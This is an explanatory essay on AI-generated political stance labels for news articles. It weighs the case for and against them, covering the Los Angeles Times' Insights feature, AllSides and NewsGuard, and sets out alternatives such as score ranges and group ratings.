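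There are at least three possible explanations. The advice may have worked, outlets that were already near the centre may have been more likely to buy it, or AllSides may judge its clients leniently. An independent team could test these explanations by asking blind raters to score articles from before and after each outlet became a client, along with articles from the same periods at similar outlets that never became clients. If only the clients moved toward the centre, the advice probably worked.

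### The case for showing scores to readers

Supporters can point out that readers already judge news organisations, usually with less information than a scorer has. CJR cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 77 per cent of American adults said news organisations tend to favour one side. Trust in national news organisations fell from 76 per cent in 2016 to 56 per cent in 2025. Readers might be better off with a score for the particular article than with a general suspicion of the industry.

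But a poll showing that readers suspect bias doesn't show that a label would improve their judgement. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, readers moved toward GPT-4o's label whether or not it matched the outlet's. One *Los Angeles Times* reader also found the idea insulting, since most people can tell where an opinion columnist stands. He has a point about columns, because people agree most about openly partisan articles, where readers need the least help. A label would be more informative on a news report with a subtle slant, but scores are less reliable for those reports.

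Another argument is that people can inspect a stated method. An editor who thinks a column leans too far left may never explain why, whereas the Media Bias Detector publishes its definition and its prompt. Anyone can disagree with the definition, rerun the same articles, or look for a group of articles that is scored unfairly.

This is an advantage when the publisher provides the method. On its Insights page, the *Los Angeles Times* says that AI produces the analysis but doesn't define "center-left" or report how often people agreed with the analysis. Readers can't tell what a model learned in training even from a published prompt, but they can inspect its results, so a public set of scored articles would probably help them more than a long description of the software.

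Supporters also value applying one rule to everyone. A columnist's friendship with the owner doesn't affect a program's scores, and neither does fatigue. But the rule can still favour one side if its midpoint is wrong. It also has to cover every article. Soon-Shiong's letter said that Insights would appear on "some" opinion content, so a person or program had to choose which columns to label. If liberal columns were labelled more often than conservative ones, readers could get a false picture of the paper even if every label was correct.

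### The case against

Critics of these labels object that a number or a dial makes a contested definition look like a measurement. Techdirt argues that such tools validate a wealthy owner's idea of objectivity rather than enforce genuine objectivity. Joan Donovan, a journalism professor quoted by CJR, compares some of the rating companies to referees "in a game that has very few rules".

Techdirt's article is a polemic and offers no evidence that Soon-Shiong tuned Insights to match his opinions. AllSides complained that the labels favoured liberal articles, which would be odd if he had tuned them to help Trump. The objection to false precision is better, but it doesn't rule out all scores. Economists disagree about how to define poverty, but they still publish poverty rates with a definition that others can challenge. A stance score could work the same way if the publisher stated the definition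 beside the score and didn't call the score a measure of bias.

A more serious danger is that editors will aim for the centre. Soon-Shiong said his paper needed to be a "middle-of-the-road, trustworthy source", as if the two qualities went together. Techdirt uses the journalism professor Jay Rosen's term "view from nowhere" for the habit of treating conflicting claims as equal when the evidence favours one of them. A scale from "left" to "right" gives editors another reason to do this, because a false compromise can score closer to the centre than a true statement that helps one party.

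AllSides could reply that its news pages show articles from the left, centre and right side by side, and that this doesn't require any of them to be moderate. That is a good defence of the news pages but a weaker one of the certification, which rewards outlets for balance.

The risk is greatest for accurate reports of misconduct. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed racist remarks that several Democratic politicians in Los Angeles had made in private. A scorer that measures how an article reflects on the parties would place that reporting on the right. The score would be correct under its definition, but a reader who took it as a measure of bias would think less of the newspaper for reporting something true.

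Publishers could reduce the problem by showing how other outlets scored on the same event. If an article scored +3 and the other outlets' articles averaged +2.8, readers could see that the event itself explains most of the score. This works less well for a newspaper's own investigation, because on the first day nobody else has the story.

Writers may also change their articles to suit the scores. AllSides sells its Bias Checker to newsrooms to give journalists feedback before publication, "like Grammarly for bias". This feedback will sometimes improve an article, for instance by catching an insulting word the reporter had missed. But a reporter could also move a score toward the centre by adding an empty quotation from the other party or cutting an accurate but damaging detail.

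USAFacts, a site funded by former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer, shows what very cautious neutrality can look like. It doesn't have to meet a stance score, but it uses as few adjectives as possible, conducts no interviews and rarely covers forecasts. CJR reports that when National Guard troops were patrolling American cities, the site explained what the Guard is and how many people serve in it, without photographs of clashes or descriptions of violence. The information may have been entirely accurate, but readers who wanted to know what the troops were doing would have had to look elsewhere.

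Journalists already adjust their work to suit editors, traffic figures and angry readers. Researchers could test whether a stance meter makes this better or worse by giving it to a random half of a newsroom's reporters. Readers who don't know which reporters had it would then judge the articles for accuracy and missing facts as well as stance. If the stance scores moved toward the centre while the ratings for accuracy and completeness got worse, the reporters would be writing to suit the meter.

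### When a rating decides who gets the advertising

A reader can disagree with a label, but an advertiser's software may simply exclude the article. The closest commercial example is NewsGuard, which rates credibility rather than stance. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, writes that NewsGuard had been selling its 100-point credibility ratings to advertisers, to steer them away from "unreliable" sources, before it offered the same data to AI companies in February 2023.

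Critics from both sides dispute these ratings. Sibarium complains in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* that NewsGuard rates *China Daily*, which the article calls Chinese propaganda, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax. Techdirt complains that NewsGuard is too kind to Fox News. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the ratings are fair, though rating companies may be tempted to say they do. The ratings could be too harsh on one outlet and too generous to another.

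Advertisers have an obvious reason to care about credibility, but not about political stance. Using stance scores like credibility ratings would penalise articles for having an opinion, and small scoring errors would have large effects on articles near the cutoff.

For example, an advertiser might avoid any article that scores 3 or more points from the midpoint. Suppose the scorer places every article half a point too far right and also makes normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two articles with true scores of −2.5 and +2.5 are equally extreme, and neither should lose its advertising. The right-leaning one would lose it 50 per cent of the time, and the left-leaning one only 16 per cent. A regulator that used the same scores as evidence of unfair coverage would make the same mistake, with more serious consequences for the publisher.

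### Other ways to display a score

A single label misleads readers easily because it is easy to read. The table compares it with four alternatives, using an invented article scored on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Display | What a reader might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | "Leans right" | Hides the definition and the uncertainty |
| Range | "Probably between 0 and +3" | Often too wide to be useful |
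| Ratings by group | "Democrats: +2. Republicans: 0" | Needs many raters for each article |
| Passages | Two highlighted sentences, with reasons | Cannot highlight what the article leaves out |
| Outlet patterns | "This paper's economic coverage averages +0.4" | Does not describe the article being read |

The easiest improvement is to publish a range instead of a single score. A publisher can set its width by checking how far the model's scores fell from human ratings of other articles. For the model that Braghieri and colleagues trained, a range of half a point on either side of the score would have included the human rating for 83 per cent of the test articles. The publisher should check this percentage separately for partisan articles. If an article's range includes both "centre" and "leans right", an honest label would state that the scorer can't distinguish between the two.

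Separate ratings from Democrats and Republicans would show readers when the two groups see an article differently, which an average hides. AllSides already collects this kind of information in its audits, which show clients how different parts of their audience react to their content and why. Publishing some of those results would give readers more information than a centre rating does, although a newsroom might be less willing to pay for an audit that its critics could read.

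Highlighted passages let readers check a label against the article. A reader who sees that the label depends on the word "regime", for example, can decide whether the word is fair. But reasons can persuade people even when the label is doubtful, as they seem to have done in the GPT-4o experiment. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its score. Publishers could show the passages that count against the label as well as those that support it.

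AllSides is also developing AllStances, a tool that would use AI to set out perhaps ten positions on an issue instead of using a left-right scale. AllSides' editor in chief, Henry Brechter, told CJR that the current system is "too confined to the left/right binary". The new tool wouldn't need to define a centre, but someone would still have to decide which positions deserve to be included, which is the problem behind the Klan note. Brechter said the team had already discussed whether the tool should be able to argue for "the most horrible things you can imagine".

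Showing only patterns across many articles makes the best use of imperfect scores, because averaging reduces random errors. It also avoids attaching a doubtful label to any one writer. Soon-Shiong's plan to analyse 50 years of editorials and columns took this approach, and was in some ways a better idea than the labels. But an editorial from 1975 could look conservative by the standards of 2024 and liberal by those of its own time, so a fair analysis would have to report which standard it used, or score the archive by both.
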